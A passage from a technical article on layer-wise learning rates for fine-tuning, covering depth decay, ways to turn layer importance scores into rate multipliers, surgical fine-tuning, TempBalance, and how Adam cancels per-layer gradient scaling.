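| BERT-base | 12 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| ELECTRA-Base | 12 | 0.8 | 0.086 | 0.39 |
| ELECTRA-Large | 24 | 0.9 | 0.089 | 0.38 |
| EVA-02 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.020 | 0.27 |
| OlmoEarth v1.2 | 12 | 0.65 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| Imaginary deep model | 24 | 0.65 | 0.00005 | 0.12 |

Tseng and colleagues found that decay worked better than their previous recipe, which froze the pretrained layers for the first fifth of training and then trained everything at one rate. With their smallest model, decay did better in 10 of 15 tests. They didn't compare decay with training every layer at one rate from the start, so the gain could come from dropping the frozen period.

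The BERT setting comes from *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019), which did include a uniform rate. The table gives test error on IMDb in percent.

| Top learning rate | Factor 1 | Factor 0.95 | Factor 0.90 | Factor 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000025 | 5.52 | 5.46 | 5.44 | 5.58 |
| 0.000020 | 5.42 | 5.40 | 5.52 | 5.65 |

The best run with depth decay beat the best uniform run by only 0.02 points, or five reviews out of 25,000, yet the paper concludes that decay is effective. The higher learning rate worked best with the steeper decay factor of 0.90, and the lower one with 0.95. In both cases, the average rate over the 12 layers was about 0.000015. Decay may therefore have helped mainly by lowering a rate that was slightly too high. The comparison doesn't include a uniform run at 0.000015, which would have tested this.

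Results from this period also warrant caution because a common version of Adam for BERT left out the bias correction to its running averages. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* found that restoring this correction reduced the benefits of several methods for stabilising training.

### A score assumed from position

Depth decay can be written as a mapping from scores to learning rates:

$$m_l = e^{-\lambda r_l}, \qquad r_l = L - l, \qquad \lambda = -\ln d$$

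Here $r_l$, the number of layers above layer $l$, acts as a retention score, and a higher score means smaller steps. The constant $\lambda$ controls how strongly the score affects the rate. It is 0.96 for ULMFiT's rule and 0.11 for a per-layer factor of 0.9. L2-LoRA does something similar when it replaces its traced scores with a fixed curve over depth.

One could also treat the multipliers as task scores that rise towards the output. Either way, the scheme assumes that the layers most useful for the new task are the least important for old abilities. It cannot represent a layer that matters for both, or for neither.

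If the traced scores in the six-layer example measure how important each layer is to an ability we want to keep, depth decay protects the wrong layers. Layers 1 and 6 have the same low score, but layer 6's learning rate is 119 times as high. Layer 4 has the highest score, but its learning rate is higher than those of the three layers below it.

A measured score is worth computing only if it adds information beyond the layer's position. Many scores rise or fall with depth, and in Zuo and colleagues' experiment, training the first layers often worked about as well as choosing layers by zero-ablation. A simple check is the rank correlation between the scores and the layer numbers. If it is close to 1 or −1, the score-based scheme is largely depth decay, possibly in reverse.

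### When the early layers need training

The assumption behind depth decay is most likely to fail when the inputs differ from those in pretraining. The lower layers may then extract the wrong features, and training only the upper layers can't recover information that the lower layers have lost.

Graemer and Di Caprio tested this with EVA-02, pretrained on ordinary photographs. They fine-tuned it to recognise cell types in phase-contrast microscope images, which are nearly grey and contain bright halos around the cells. A uniform rate gave 91.0% accuracy, a factor of 0.85 gave 91.1%, and the original factor of 0.70 gave 90.5%. The drop in accuracy with 0.70 was small but appeared with all three random seeds. They suspect that steep decay held back early layers that needed to adapt to the new images.

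That is plausible, but over 12 layers a factor of 0.70 also lowers the average rate to 27% of the top rate. Unless the top rate rises to compensate, the whole model trains more slowly, which could also reduce accuracy. Training every layer at that average rate would separate the two explanations. *Surgical Fine-Tuning* provides more direct evidence from vision, since training only an early block worked best on corrupted images.

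It is less clear whether this applies to language models. In the repair experiment on noisy maths problems, the inputs had also changed, yet the last layers were the safest place for adapters. Typos may differ from image noise because pretraining data already contains many of them. A new script or an unfamiliar file format might be more like the microscope images.

The argument for protecting lower layers also does not apply to a network trained from scratch, which has no pretrained features to lose. Even so, Vysyaraju, Duvvuri and colleagues (2026) found in *Layerwise Learning-Rate Scaling in Vision Networks* that ULMFiT's rule could beat a uniform rate in such networks, and did so more often when the base rate was ten times as high.

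### Large language models

Vysyaraju and colleagues say that depth decay is still routine when fine-tuning pretrained transformers for text and images, but their examples are BERT-era models and vision transformers. For large language models, *One LR Doesn't Fit All* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single learning rate for all layers as the usual practice.

Compute may be one reason. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) mentions earlier work that tuned a separate rate for each layer of BERT, and notes that this takes a lot of compute in large models because every trial requires a full fine-tuning run. This objection doesn't apply to depth decay, which adds one setting however many layers the model has.

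A more serious problem is that layer-wise schemes often lose their advantage once the uniform rate is well chosen. He and colleagues compared three earlier schemes with a tuned uniform rate when pretraining models of 60 million to 1 billion weights. None of the three beat the uniform rate at any size. Their own method did, reducing perplexity from 9.77 to 9.59 in the largest model. It sets rates from measurements of the weight matrices and gives the embeddings five times the base rate, whereas depth decay would give them the lowest rate. However, none of these schemes is depth decay, and a model being pretrained has no earlier abilities to protect.

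Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested depth decay in *Learning Rate Engineering* by applying ULMFiT's factor to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with six layers. Depth decay was less accurate than both SGD at a fixed rate and Adam. On TREC-6, it reached 84.6%, compared with 96.6% for SGD and 97.6% for Adam. The gap was smaller on IMDb, where depth decay reached 88.6%, SGD 90.5% and Adam 90.8%.

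Yao and colleagues attribute the poor TREC-6 result to training from scratch, but they describe fine-tuning a pretrained model. Another possible explanation, based on the six-layer calculation, is that the lowest layer trained at under 1% of the top rate for only about 850 steps. The methods also differed in optimiser and base rate, so the result is better evidence against copying the factor of 2.6 than against depth decay in general.

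Depth decay could still help with retention, but here too a lower rate for every layer might help as much. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) cites evidence that low learning rates partly reduce forgetting when language models are fine-tuned. However, *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* found that a small fixed rate severely limited learning of the new task. Depth decay would be worth using if it kept more of the old abilities than a uniformly lower rate did, for the same gain on the new task. None of these 2026 papers tests that on a large language model.

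It therefore makes sense to tune the factor, with 1 among the options. In a 32-layer model, factors of 1, 0.96 and 0.93 give the lowest layer 100%, about 30% and about 10% of the top rate. The base rate needs retuning for each factor, because a smaller factor also lowers the average learning rate. A score-based scheme has to beat the best of these runs.

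## Turning scores into learning-rate multipliers

Depth decay computes each layer's multiplier from its position. Using measured scores instead requires a function that turns the scores $s_1, \dots, s_L$ into multipliers $m_1, \dots, m_L$. The choice of function has a large effect. In the six-layer example, one common function sets layer 1's learning rate to 59% of the base rate, while another freezes the layer.

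### The procedure

1. Clean the scores. Average them over several draws of prompts, decide how to treat negative effects, and leave out the embeddings, output head and normalisation weights, which need their own settings.
2. Choose a direction. Multipliers should rise with a task score and fall with a retention score.
3. Choose a function. A steep one makes sense only if the sizes of the scores are reliable, not just their order.
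4. Normalise the multipliers to a mean of 1, so that the scheme redistributes the learning rate without raising or lowering it overall. (A fair test still needs a rate-matched control.)
5. Clip extreme values, for example to between 0.25 and 4, and normalise again.
6. Give each layer its own parameter group in the optimiser, with the learning rate $m_l\eta$.
7. Decide whether to recompute the scores during training, and how often.

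If layers differ in size, the mean in step 4 should weight each multiplier by the number of weights it applies to. Even this may not keep the overall rate the same. In vision networks trained from scratch, Vysyaraju and colleagues found that a different average predicted accuracy better. It raises each multiplier to the power 0.35, takes the mean, and raises the result to the power 1/0.35, which gives slow layers more influence. Multipliers of 0.30, 0.60, 1.80, 2.10, 0.90 and 0.30 have an ordinary mean of 1, but this average is 0.84. The exponent comes mostly from one-epoch runs in which no multiplier exceeded 1, so it might not apply to fine-tuning.

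In the same experiments, schemes that trained some group of layers at 0.01 of the base rate or less did about 1.2 points worse than this average predicted, which is a reason to avoid very small multipliers. It is simpler to freeze a layer that would get one, or to keep its multiplier at 0.1 or above.

### The functions on the six-layer example

Several common functions belong to one family:

$$m_l = \frac{s_l^{\gamma}}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_k s_k^{\gamma}}$$

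The mean is always 1, and $\gamma$ sets both the strength and the direction. With $\gamma = 1$ the multipliers are proportional to the scores, with $\gamma = \tfrac12$ they follow the square root, and with $\gamma = 0$ every layer trains at the base rate. A negative $\gamma$ protects layers with high scores. Min-max scaling is a different kind of function, which stretches the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1:

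$$m_l = \frac{s_l - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $s_l$ | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Proportional ($\gamma = 1$) | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 2.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Square root ($\gamma = \tfrac12$) | 0.59 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 1.55 | 1.01 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Min-max | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.39 |
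| Protective: $1 - s_l$, mean 1 | 1.14 | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1 |
| Protective: $\gamma = -\tfrac12$ | 1.47 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.47 | 1 |

Proportional scaling keeps the sevenfold gap between the highest and lowest scores, and square-root scaling reduces it to 2.6-fold. Min-max scaling freezes layers 1 and 6 and cuts the average rate to 39% of the base rate. It always freezes the lowest-scoring layer, however important that layer is. If the scores ranged only from 0.160 to 0.173, a difference that could easily be noise, the multipliers would still range from 0 to 1.

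Using $1 - s_l$ has the opposite problem. When the scores sum to 1 across a deep network, each score is small, so $1 - s_l$ is close to 1 for every layer. In a 32-layer model, a layer with three times the average score would train only about 6% more slowly than a layer with the average score. A negative $\gamma$ protects important layers more strongly, and its effect doesn't weaken as the network gets deeper. However, it gives a very high rate to any layer whose score is close to zero, so the multipliers need clipping.

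Outliers affect the functions differently. Suppose layer 4's indirect effect came out as 70 percentage points instead of 7. Layer 3's effect hasn't changed, but its multiplier falls from 1.80 to 0.43 under proportional scaling, from 1.44 to 0.92 under the square root, and from 0.83 to 0.07 under min-max scaling. Layer 4's multiplier rises to 5.06 under proportional scaling and 3.14 under the square root. Min-max scaling keeps it at 1 but nearly stops the rest of the network from training. Replacing the scores with their ranks removes this problem but exaggerates tiny differences.

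When one raw score is an outlier, clipping works best on the raw scores, because clipping the multipliers afterwards doesn't restore the other layers' relative rates. Otherwise, clipping either the scores or the multipliers works. Clipping the proportional multipliers to between 0.5 and 2 gives a mean of 1.05, and dividing by that mean lowers the smallest multipliers to 0.48, slightly below the limit.

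The square root is a reasonable default for causal scores, because their magnitudes depend on how one corrupts the input. It's worth trying a few values of $\gamma$, including 0, because a uniform rate might work best.

### Surgical fine-tuning

The main precedent for setting learning rates from scores comes from vision. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, by Lee, Chen and colleagues, first tested which part of a network needs to change when the data change. They trained image classifiers on one dataset, then adapted them to a small amount of data that differed in a known way, training a single block of layers in each run and freezing the rest.

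The best block depended on the type of change. The first block was best for corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy photographs. A middle block was best when the classes stayed the same but contained new kinds of object. The last layer was best when the relationship between features and labels changed. One such dataset kept the images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, but replaced each label $y$ with $9 - y$.

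A two-layer network $v^\top\phi(Bx)$ shows why. Here $B$ and $v$ are the weights of the first and last layers, and $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. If an invertible matrix $A$ distorts every input from $x$ to $Ax$, replacing $B$ with $BA^{-1}$ undoes the distortion exactly. Changing only $v$ can't always do this, because the distortion may move information into a direction that $B$ discards. If every label is instead multiplied by $t$, replacing $v$ with $tv$ fits the new labels.

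Finding the best block this way takes one training run per block. Lee, Chen and colleagues therefore also tested Auto-RGN, which sets the rates during a single run using the relative gradient norm (gradient norm divided by weight norm). At each epoch it computes this ratio for every tensor, treating a layer's weights and biases as separate tensors. It then normalises the ratios to between 0 and 1 and multiplies the base rate by them. Their other method, Auto-SNR, normalises a signal-to-noise ratio in the same way and freezes every layer whose value is below a threshold, which has to be tuned.

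The paper doesn't specify how Auto-RGN normalises the values. Min-max scaling and division by the largest value would both fit the description. *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos*, which borrows the method, divides by the largest value. *Comparison of fine-tuning strategies for transfer learning in medical image classification* (2024) describes the rates as proportional to the normalised values, which fits either method. In the six-layer example, dividing by the largest value would give 0.14, 0.29, 0.86, 1, 0.43 and 0.14, so no layer would freeze. Anyone reproducing Auto-RGN should report which normalisation they used.

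Both versions lower the average learning rate, and both let one tensor with an unusually large ratio slow down all the others. They also discard the overall size of the gradients, so the tensor with the largest ratio trains at the full base rate even near the end of training, when every layer's gradient may be small.

The table gives percent accuracy after adaptation. The last column shows the result of training each block separately and choosing the best on held-out data.

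| Change in the data | Dataset | Full fine-tuning | Auto-SNR | Auto-RGN | Best block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted images | CIFAR-C | 79.9 | 80.9 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| Corrupted images | ImageNet-C | 50.7 | 49.9 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| New kinds of object | Living-17 | 92.8 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| New kinds of object | Entity-30 | 79.3 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Flipped labels | CIFAR-Flip | 85.9 | 17.3 | 87.7 | 93.8 |
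| Misleading backgrounds | Waterbirds | 88.0 | 86.3 | 88.0 | 89.9 |
| Hair colour linked to gender | CelebA | 82.2 | 78.5 | 82.2 | 86.2 |

Auto-RGN had an average rank of 1.29 among the six methods that need only one run, compared with 2.71 for full fine-tuning and 4.14 for Auto-SNR. The improvement is smaller than these ranks suggest. Auto-RGN gained 0.8 points on average over full fine-tuning and tied with it on two datasets, while choosing the best block gained 2.8 points. Auto-RGN trailed the best block most on CIFAR-Flip, where only the last layer needed to change, possibly because it slows the other layers but keeps training most of them. Auto-SNR's 17.3% on the same dataset suggests that its threshold froze a layer that had to change.

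In another test with a known right answer, Lee, Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights of one part of a trained network and then fine-tuned it. Accuracy is again in percent.

| Part with added noise | Train that part only | Train everything | Auto-RGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | 92.5 | 87.8 | 92.0 |
| Second block | 92.6 | 91.9 | 92.7 |
| Third block | 92.1 | 92.0 | 92.5 |
| Last layer | 91.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |

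Auto-RGN gave the damaged part higher multipliers than the rest of the network in every case, which is good evidence that the relative gradient norm can locate a fault. Knowing the location mattered most for the first block, where training only the last layer reached just 33.7%. But the test is unusually favourable, because the damage is confined to one part and restoring the original weights would repair it completely. A new language task probably has no single layer responsible for it.

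### Later tests of Auto-RGN

Auto-RGN's consistent advantage in the original paper didn't carry over to a wider range of tasks. *Bio-Inspired Fine-Tuning for Selective Transfer Learning in Image Classification* (Davila, Colan and Hasegawa, 2026) compared it with full fine-tuning on nine image datasets, using a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. Auto-RGN did better on five and worse on four, and its average accuracy was 0.2 points lower. Its largest gain was 0.6 points, on images of skin lesions, and its largest loss was 2.3 points, on textures.

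The optimiser may matter too. Lee, Chen and colleagues trained parts of a vision transformer on tissue images from a new hospital. The best choice of layers beat full fine-tuning by 3.3 points with SGD, but by only 0.5 points with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. The AdamW model had already reached 96.2% before it saw any images from the new hospital, so it had little room to improve. On satellite images, training all of a larger vision transformer with AdamW did slightly better than training any of the parts they tried (52.9% against at most 52.4%). With a smaller transformer, full fine-tuning was unstable and reached only 29.2%, while training the last three blocks reached 46.1%. These results concern the choice of layers, not Auto-RGN, but they suggest that Auto-RGN's benefit could also depend on the model and optimiser.

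### Scores from the weights alone

Another group of schemes scores layers without any task data. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, introduced TempBalance, which estimates how well trained each layer is from its weight matrix $W$. They compute the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. In well-trained networks, a few eigenvalues tend to be much larger than the rest, which gives their distribution a heavy tail. With the $n$ eigenvalues sorted from largest to smallest as $e_1 \ge e_2 \ge \dots$, the score is

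$$s_l = 1 + \frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(e_i / e_{k+1})}, \qquad k = \frac{n}{2}$$

A heavier tail makes the logarithms larger and the score smaller. A high score therefore suggests that a layer needs more training, so TempBalance gives that layer a higher learning rate. The score measures a layer's general condition, so it is neither a task score nor a retention score.

TempBalance maps the scores onto a range from about 0.5 to 1.5 times the base rate:

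$$m_l = 0.5 + \frac{s_l - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

Zhou and colleagues chose this form because multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change the result. This helps when different ways of estimating the tail give scores on different scales. Since the lowest multiplier is 0.5, noisy scores also do less harm than with a range that starts at 0. TempBalance was more accurate than SGD with a single tuned learning rate in all the main comparisons on image classifiers trained from scratch, with five seeds each. Recomputing the scores every epoch added about 6% to the training time of a small network.

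Liu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Balancing Helps Low-data Training and Fine-tuning*, adapted TempBalance to fine-tuning language models. They compare each score with the mean $\bar s$ and use a smooth curve that flattens at both ends:

$$m_l = 10^{\,w\left(\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\tau(s_l - \bar s)}} - \frac12\right)}$$

The width $w$ limits the multipliers to between $10^{-w/2}$ and $10^{w/2}$, which is 0.32 to 3.16 when $w = 1$. An outlier's multiplier can't exceed these limits, though the outlier still shifts the mean. But the multipliers now depend on the scale of the scores. With $\tau = 10$, the setting that often worked best for Liu and colleagues, the six-layer scores give multipliers from 0.55 to 2.30. If the same effects were expressed in percentage points (1, 2, 6, 7, 3 and 1), all six multipliers would be close to a limit. Applying this function to a different kind of score therefore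 requires retuning $\tau$ or standardising the scores first.

They also found that a single rate for each transformer layer, based on the average score of its matrices, consistently worked better than a separate rate for each matrix. The matrices differ in shape, which affects their eigenvalues regardless of how well the matrices are trained. Gains were larger with less training data, reaching at most 9.9% for RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, on classifying the sentiment of sentences, and 1.97% for LLaMA-7B on science questions. Typical gains were smaller.

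### The heavy-tail-guided schedule

He et al. use the same kind of score to pretrain language models, but their multipliers run from 1 to 5. They keep the base rate that worked best when every layer shared one rate, so no layer's rate falls below it.

The paper's results count against the explanation that its gains come simply from a higher average rate. For a model of 135 million weights, the best uniform rate gave a perplexity of 17.9. Doubling that rate raised perplexity to 18.1, and multiplying it by five raised perplexity to 70.8. The layer-wise schedule reached 17.0, compared with 17.97 when the multipliers were assigned at random and 27.18 when they were reversed so that the highest scores had the lowest rates. Models of 350 million and 1 billion weights showed the same pattern. This is strong evidence that it matters which parts get the high rates, but weaker evidence that each layer's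 score is informative, because the embeddings always train at five times the base rate and contribute part of the gain. The paper doesn't specify whether the random version kept this setting.

He et al. also compared functions for turning scores into multipliers. At the best base rate, perplexity was 17.86 with a uniform rate, 17.02 with their min-max range, 17.16 with a mean-one square root and 17.14 with a mean-one logarithm. The choice of function therefore mattered much less than using layer-wise rates at all. At half that base rate, the min-max range's advantage over the square root grew from 0.14 to 0.39, probably because its average rate is higher, which helps more when the base rate is too low.

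In their one fine-tuning experiment, on Llama-3.2-1B, the schedule raised average accuracy on eight commonsense tasks from 52.94% to 53.58%. Most of that gain came from PIQA, which rose by 4 points, while the other seven tasks rose by an average of 0.16 points. This is very weak evidence for using the schedule in fine-tuning, where the weights have already been trained for a long time.

### Searching for the multipliers

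BioTune, the method that Davila and colleagues propose, doesn't measure importance. It searches for multipliers by trial and error, using an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate has a number $\nu_b$ between 0 and 1 for every block of layers $b$, plus a freezing threshold $\epsilon_f$:

$$m_b = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \nu_b \le \epsilon_f \\ 10^{\,2(\nu_b - 0.5)} & \text{if } \nu_b > \epsilon_f \end{cases}$$

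A block either freezes or trains at between 0.1 and 10 times the base rate. Equal changes in $\nu_b$ multiply the rate by equal factors, which suits a search over a hundredfold range. The algorithm trains each candidate briefly with three random seeds, keeps the most accurate candidates, and combines and perturbs them to produce the next generation. With ten candidates and up to ten generations, this can take about 330 short training runs.

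BioTune had the highest accuracy on eight of the nine datasets. It beat full fine-tuning by 6.4 points on flowers and 5.7 on aircraft, but by less than a point on the digit and object datasets. But Davila and colleagues tested BioTune's five best configurations and reported the highest result, which favours it over methods with only one configuration. The search can also raise the overall learning rate, so some of the gain may come from the higher rate and not from varying the rate between blocks.

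The search tended to give early layers higher rates on digits and ordinary objects, and late layers higher rates on fine-grained or specialised images. It trained under 30% of the weights on handwritten digits and skin lesions, but nearly all of them on flowers and aircraft. No fixed rule about depth would have produced all of these configurations. For a large language model, hundreds of trial runs would usually take too much compute, but a search over $\gamma$ alone needs only a few.

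### Comparing the published ranges

The table applies each published function to the six-layer scores. For BioTune's function, it uses the min-max scores as $\nu_b$ and leaves out the freezing threshold.

| Function | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division by the largest score | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| TempBalance, 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
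| Liu and colleagues, $w = 1$ | 0.55 | 0.69 | 1.96 | 2.30 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.16 |
| He and colleagues, 1 to 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 4.33 | 5 | 2.33 | 1 | 2.56 |
| BioTune, 0.1 to 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 4.64 | 10 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 2.59 |

All five put the layers in the same order, but their average rates differ by a factor of more than five. None of them normalises the mean to 1, so copying a range from one paper into another setup also changes the overall learning rate. A range that starts at 1 is especially risky if the base rate is already the highest at which training is stable.

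### Recomputing the scores

Auto-RGN and TempBalance update their multipliers every epoch. He et al. update theirs every 100 steps, but only for the first 20% of training, because the scores change little after that. Updating every 500 steps still beat a uniform learning rate.

Changing the learning rate suddenly can hurt training, partly because PyTorch also applies the new rate to gradients from earlier steps. He et al. got a perplexity of 17.03 when they moved to each new rate gradually over 50 steps, compared with 17.18 when they switched immediately.

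Causal scores take too much compute to update this often. For a short fine-tuning run, the simplest approach is to compute them once before training and again at the end of a trial run. If the layers' ranking by score has changed substantially, the original multipliers were out of date for part of the run.

### Common faults in the code

PyTorch's AdamW multiplies weight decay by the learning rate, so a layer's learning-rate multiplier $m_l$ also scales its decay. Setting the layer's decay coefficient to $\lambda / m_l$ keeps the decay the same for every layer that trains. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the coefficient is 0.33 for a multiplier of 0.30 and 0.048 for a multiplier of 2.10.

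Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually at the start of training, also scales each layer's rate. When warm-up has reached 10% of the base rate, a layer with a multiplier of 0.30 trains at 3% of the base rate. At the end of warm-up, layer 4 in the proportional scheme, which has the highest multiplier, reaches 2.1 times the base rate. If training becomes unstable at that point, this layer alone may be the cause.

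Updating the multipliers during a run can also conflict with the learning-rate schedule. Some PyTorch schedulers, such as `LambdaLR`, calculate each rate from its stored initial value, so they overwrite a new rate at the next step. Others adjust the current rate, so code that multiplies that rate by $m_l$ at every epoch compounds the multiplier. A layer with a constant multiplier of 0.5 would fall to 0.1% of the base rate after ten epochs.

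Finally, a parameter group without its own learning rate gets the optimiser's default, usually the base rate. If the embeddings are in such a group while the layers use min-max multipliers, the embeddings train at 2.6 times the layers' average rate. Weights that aren't in any group don't train. Printing the name, learning rate and weight decay of every trainable tensor, once at the start and again after warm-up, catches most of these faults.

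## Scaling gradients by layer, and what Adam does to the scaling

The training code can multiply a layer's gradient by a factor $c$ before the optimiser uses it, instead of changing the layer's learning rate. Under plain SGD, this is the same as multiplying the learning rate by $c$. Under Adam and AdamW, a constant factor has almost no effect, so a scheme that shrinks gradients to protect important layers can leave those layers training at full speed.

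### Plain SGD

With a factor $c$ on the gradient, the SGD update is

$$\theta_l \leftarrow \theta_l - \eta\,(c\, g_l) = \theta_l - (c\,\eta)\, g_l$$

A gradient factor of 0.1 therefore gives the same step as a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1. This also holds with momentum if the factor stays constant, because the running sum of gradients shrinks by the same factor. Weight decay is an exception. PyTorch's SGD adds the decay term after the training code has scaled the gradient, so a learning-rate multiplier scales the decay but a gradient factor doesn't.

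### Why Adam cancels a constant factor

Adam divides an average gradient by the square root of an average squared gradient. If every gradient in the run is $c$ times as large, with $c$ above zero, the first average is $c$ times as large and the second is $c^2$ times as large. Ignoring $\epsilon$,

$$\frac{c\,\hat u_l}{\sqrt{c^2\,\hat v_l}} = \frac{\hat u_l}{\sqrt{\hat v_l}}$$

Kingma and Ba give this derivation in the Adam paper and list the property as one of the method's advantages. The table shows the calculation for one weight whose first two gradients are 0.03 and 0.01, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

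| After two steps | $c = 1$ | $c = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.03, 0.01 | 0.003, 0.001 |
| $\hat u$ | 0.0195 | 0.00195 |
| $\sqrt{\hat v}$ | 0.0224 | 0.00224 |
| Size of Adam's second step | $0.871\,\eta$ | $0.871\,\eta$ |
| Size of SGD's second step | $0.01\,\eta$ | $0.001\,\eta$ |

Adam cancels the scaling separately for each weight. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states this for any set of positive factors, one per weight, that stay constant over time. A mask of such factors that varies from neuron to neuron therefore cancels just as a single factor for the whole layer does. AdamW's weight decay doesn't pass through the averages, so the scaling doesn't change it.

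### When the factor still has an effect

The constant $\epsilon$ breaks the cancellation when gradients are tiny. With a factor $c$, the step becomes

$$\eta\,\frac{\hat u_l}{\sqrt{\hat v_l} + \epsilon / c}$$

so a factor of 0.1 acts like raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$. For a weight with a typical gradient of $10^{-5}$, this shortens the step by about 1%. At $10^{-7}$, it shortens the step by 45%. Embeddings are a likely place for this to matter, because their gradients shrink as models get wider, and *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) recommends shrinking $\epsilon$ to match.

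Gradient clipping, which scales down the whole model's gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, can also interfere with layer scaling. Suppose two layers have gradient norms of 3 and 4 and the limit is 1. The total norm is 5, so clipping multiplies both gradients by 0.2. If the code first scales the second layer's gradient by 0.1, the total norm falls to 3.03 and clipping multiplies both by 0.33. This unintentionally makes the first layer's clipped gradient 65% larger. Adam would cancel this increase too if it were the same at every step, but the amount of clipping varies. If the code clips first and scales afterwards, Adam cancels the layer's factor as usual.

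A factor that changes during training has a temporary effect. *CreditFilter* (2026) gives a formula for a weight with a constant gradient when the factor $c$ starts after $t_0$ ordinary steps. After $n$ more steps, the step size relative to an unscaled run is

$$F_n = \frac{1 + (c-1)\,a_1}{\sqrt{1 + (c^2-1)\,a_2}}, \qquad a_j = \frac{1-\beta_j^{\,n}}{1-\beta_j^{\,t_0+n}}$$

The paper uses it for factors of at least 1, but the algebra also works for smaller ones. With $c = 0.1$ and $t_0 = 1{,}000$, it gives:

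| Steps since the factor started | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative step size | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The average gradient adjusts to a lower factor within tens of steps, but the average squared gradient takes thousands, so the layer slows down almost as much as intended and then gradually speeds up again. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, another common setting, the layer's steps never fall below 29% of their usual size and are back to 79% after 100 steps. Raising a factor is riskier, because a tenfold increase at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ briefly makes the steps about 4.5 times as long.

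Adam also cancels a factor only if it multiplies a weight's whole gradient. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) shows that when several data sources contribute to one batch, their relative weights still affect the update, because the training code combines the sources before Adam receives the result. Doubling the weight of retention examples in the loss therefore does change what the model learns.

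### Scaling that survives Adam

For one factor per layer, the simplest remedy is to set the learning rate of the layer's parameter group to $c\,\eta$. PyTorch's parameter groups contain whole tensors, so they can't give each neuron its own rate. For that, the code can scale the update after Adam has computed it. It saves the old weights, lets the optimiser take its step, and then keeps only part of the change:

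$$\theta \leftarrow \theta_{\text{before}} + c\,(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}})$$

Scaling the update also scales the weight decay, as a learning-rate multiplier does. *On Surprising Effectiveness of Masking Updates in Adaptive Optimizers* (2026) scales each block's update in this way. *Continual Learning of Numerous Tasks from Long-tail Distributions* (2024) multiplies Adam's steps by a factor that rises from 0.1 to 1 at the start of each task. Adam's first step is nearly the same size however large the gradient is, so scaling the gradient instead would have barely changed that step.

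Another option is to use the scaled gradient in Adam's first average and the original gradient in its second. The factor $c$ then appears only in the numerator of the update, so the step is $c$ times as long.

You can check an existing scheme in a few steps by training the model twice on the same batches, once with the gradient factors and once without, and measuring how far each layer moves. If each layer moves the same distance in both runs, Adam is cancelling the factors.

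### Soft masks

Continual learning trains a model on a sequence of tasks or subjects while trying to preserve what it learned from the earlier ones. A popular way to protect important parts of the model is a soft mask, which multiplies each gradient by one minus an importance score $I$ between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde g = (1 - I)\, g$$

The forward pass still uses the whole network. A hard mask would allow only scores of 0 and 1.

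Konishi, Kurokawa and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter-Level Soft-Masking for Continual Learning*, trained image classifiers with SGD, so their masks did slow changes to the important weights. After each task, they scored every weight by its gradient, normalised within its layer. They compared the soft mask with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to important weights and normally measures importance by Fisher information. They also tried the soft mask with Fisher scores and EWC with the gradient scores. The table gives the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks, in percentage points, across five sets of dissimilar tasks. With no protection, the change was −12.3.

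| Protection | Fisher scores | Gradient scores |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | −10.9 | −8.9 |
| Soft mask | −7.5 | −4.0 |

The soft mask led to less forgetting with either score. This is good evidence that soft masks work under SGD, but it doesn't establish that they work under Adam.

Ke, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-training of Language Models*, used Adam to train RoBERTa on six bodies of text in turn, including restaurant reviews and medical papers, for 2,500 steps each. Their masks covered the weights of attention heads and neurons and stayed fixed while the model trained on each body of text. To measure retention, they fine-tuned the model on a classification task for each subject, once right after training on that subject and again after all six. The average score fell by 1.14 points between the two tests without protection and rose by 1.09 points with their full method,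 which also adds a contrastive loss to separate new knowledge from old. With the mask but not the contrastive loss, it rose by 0.54 points.

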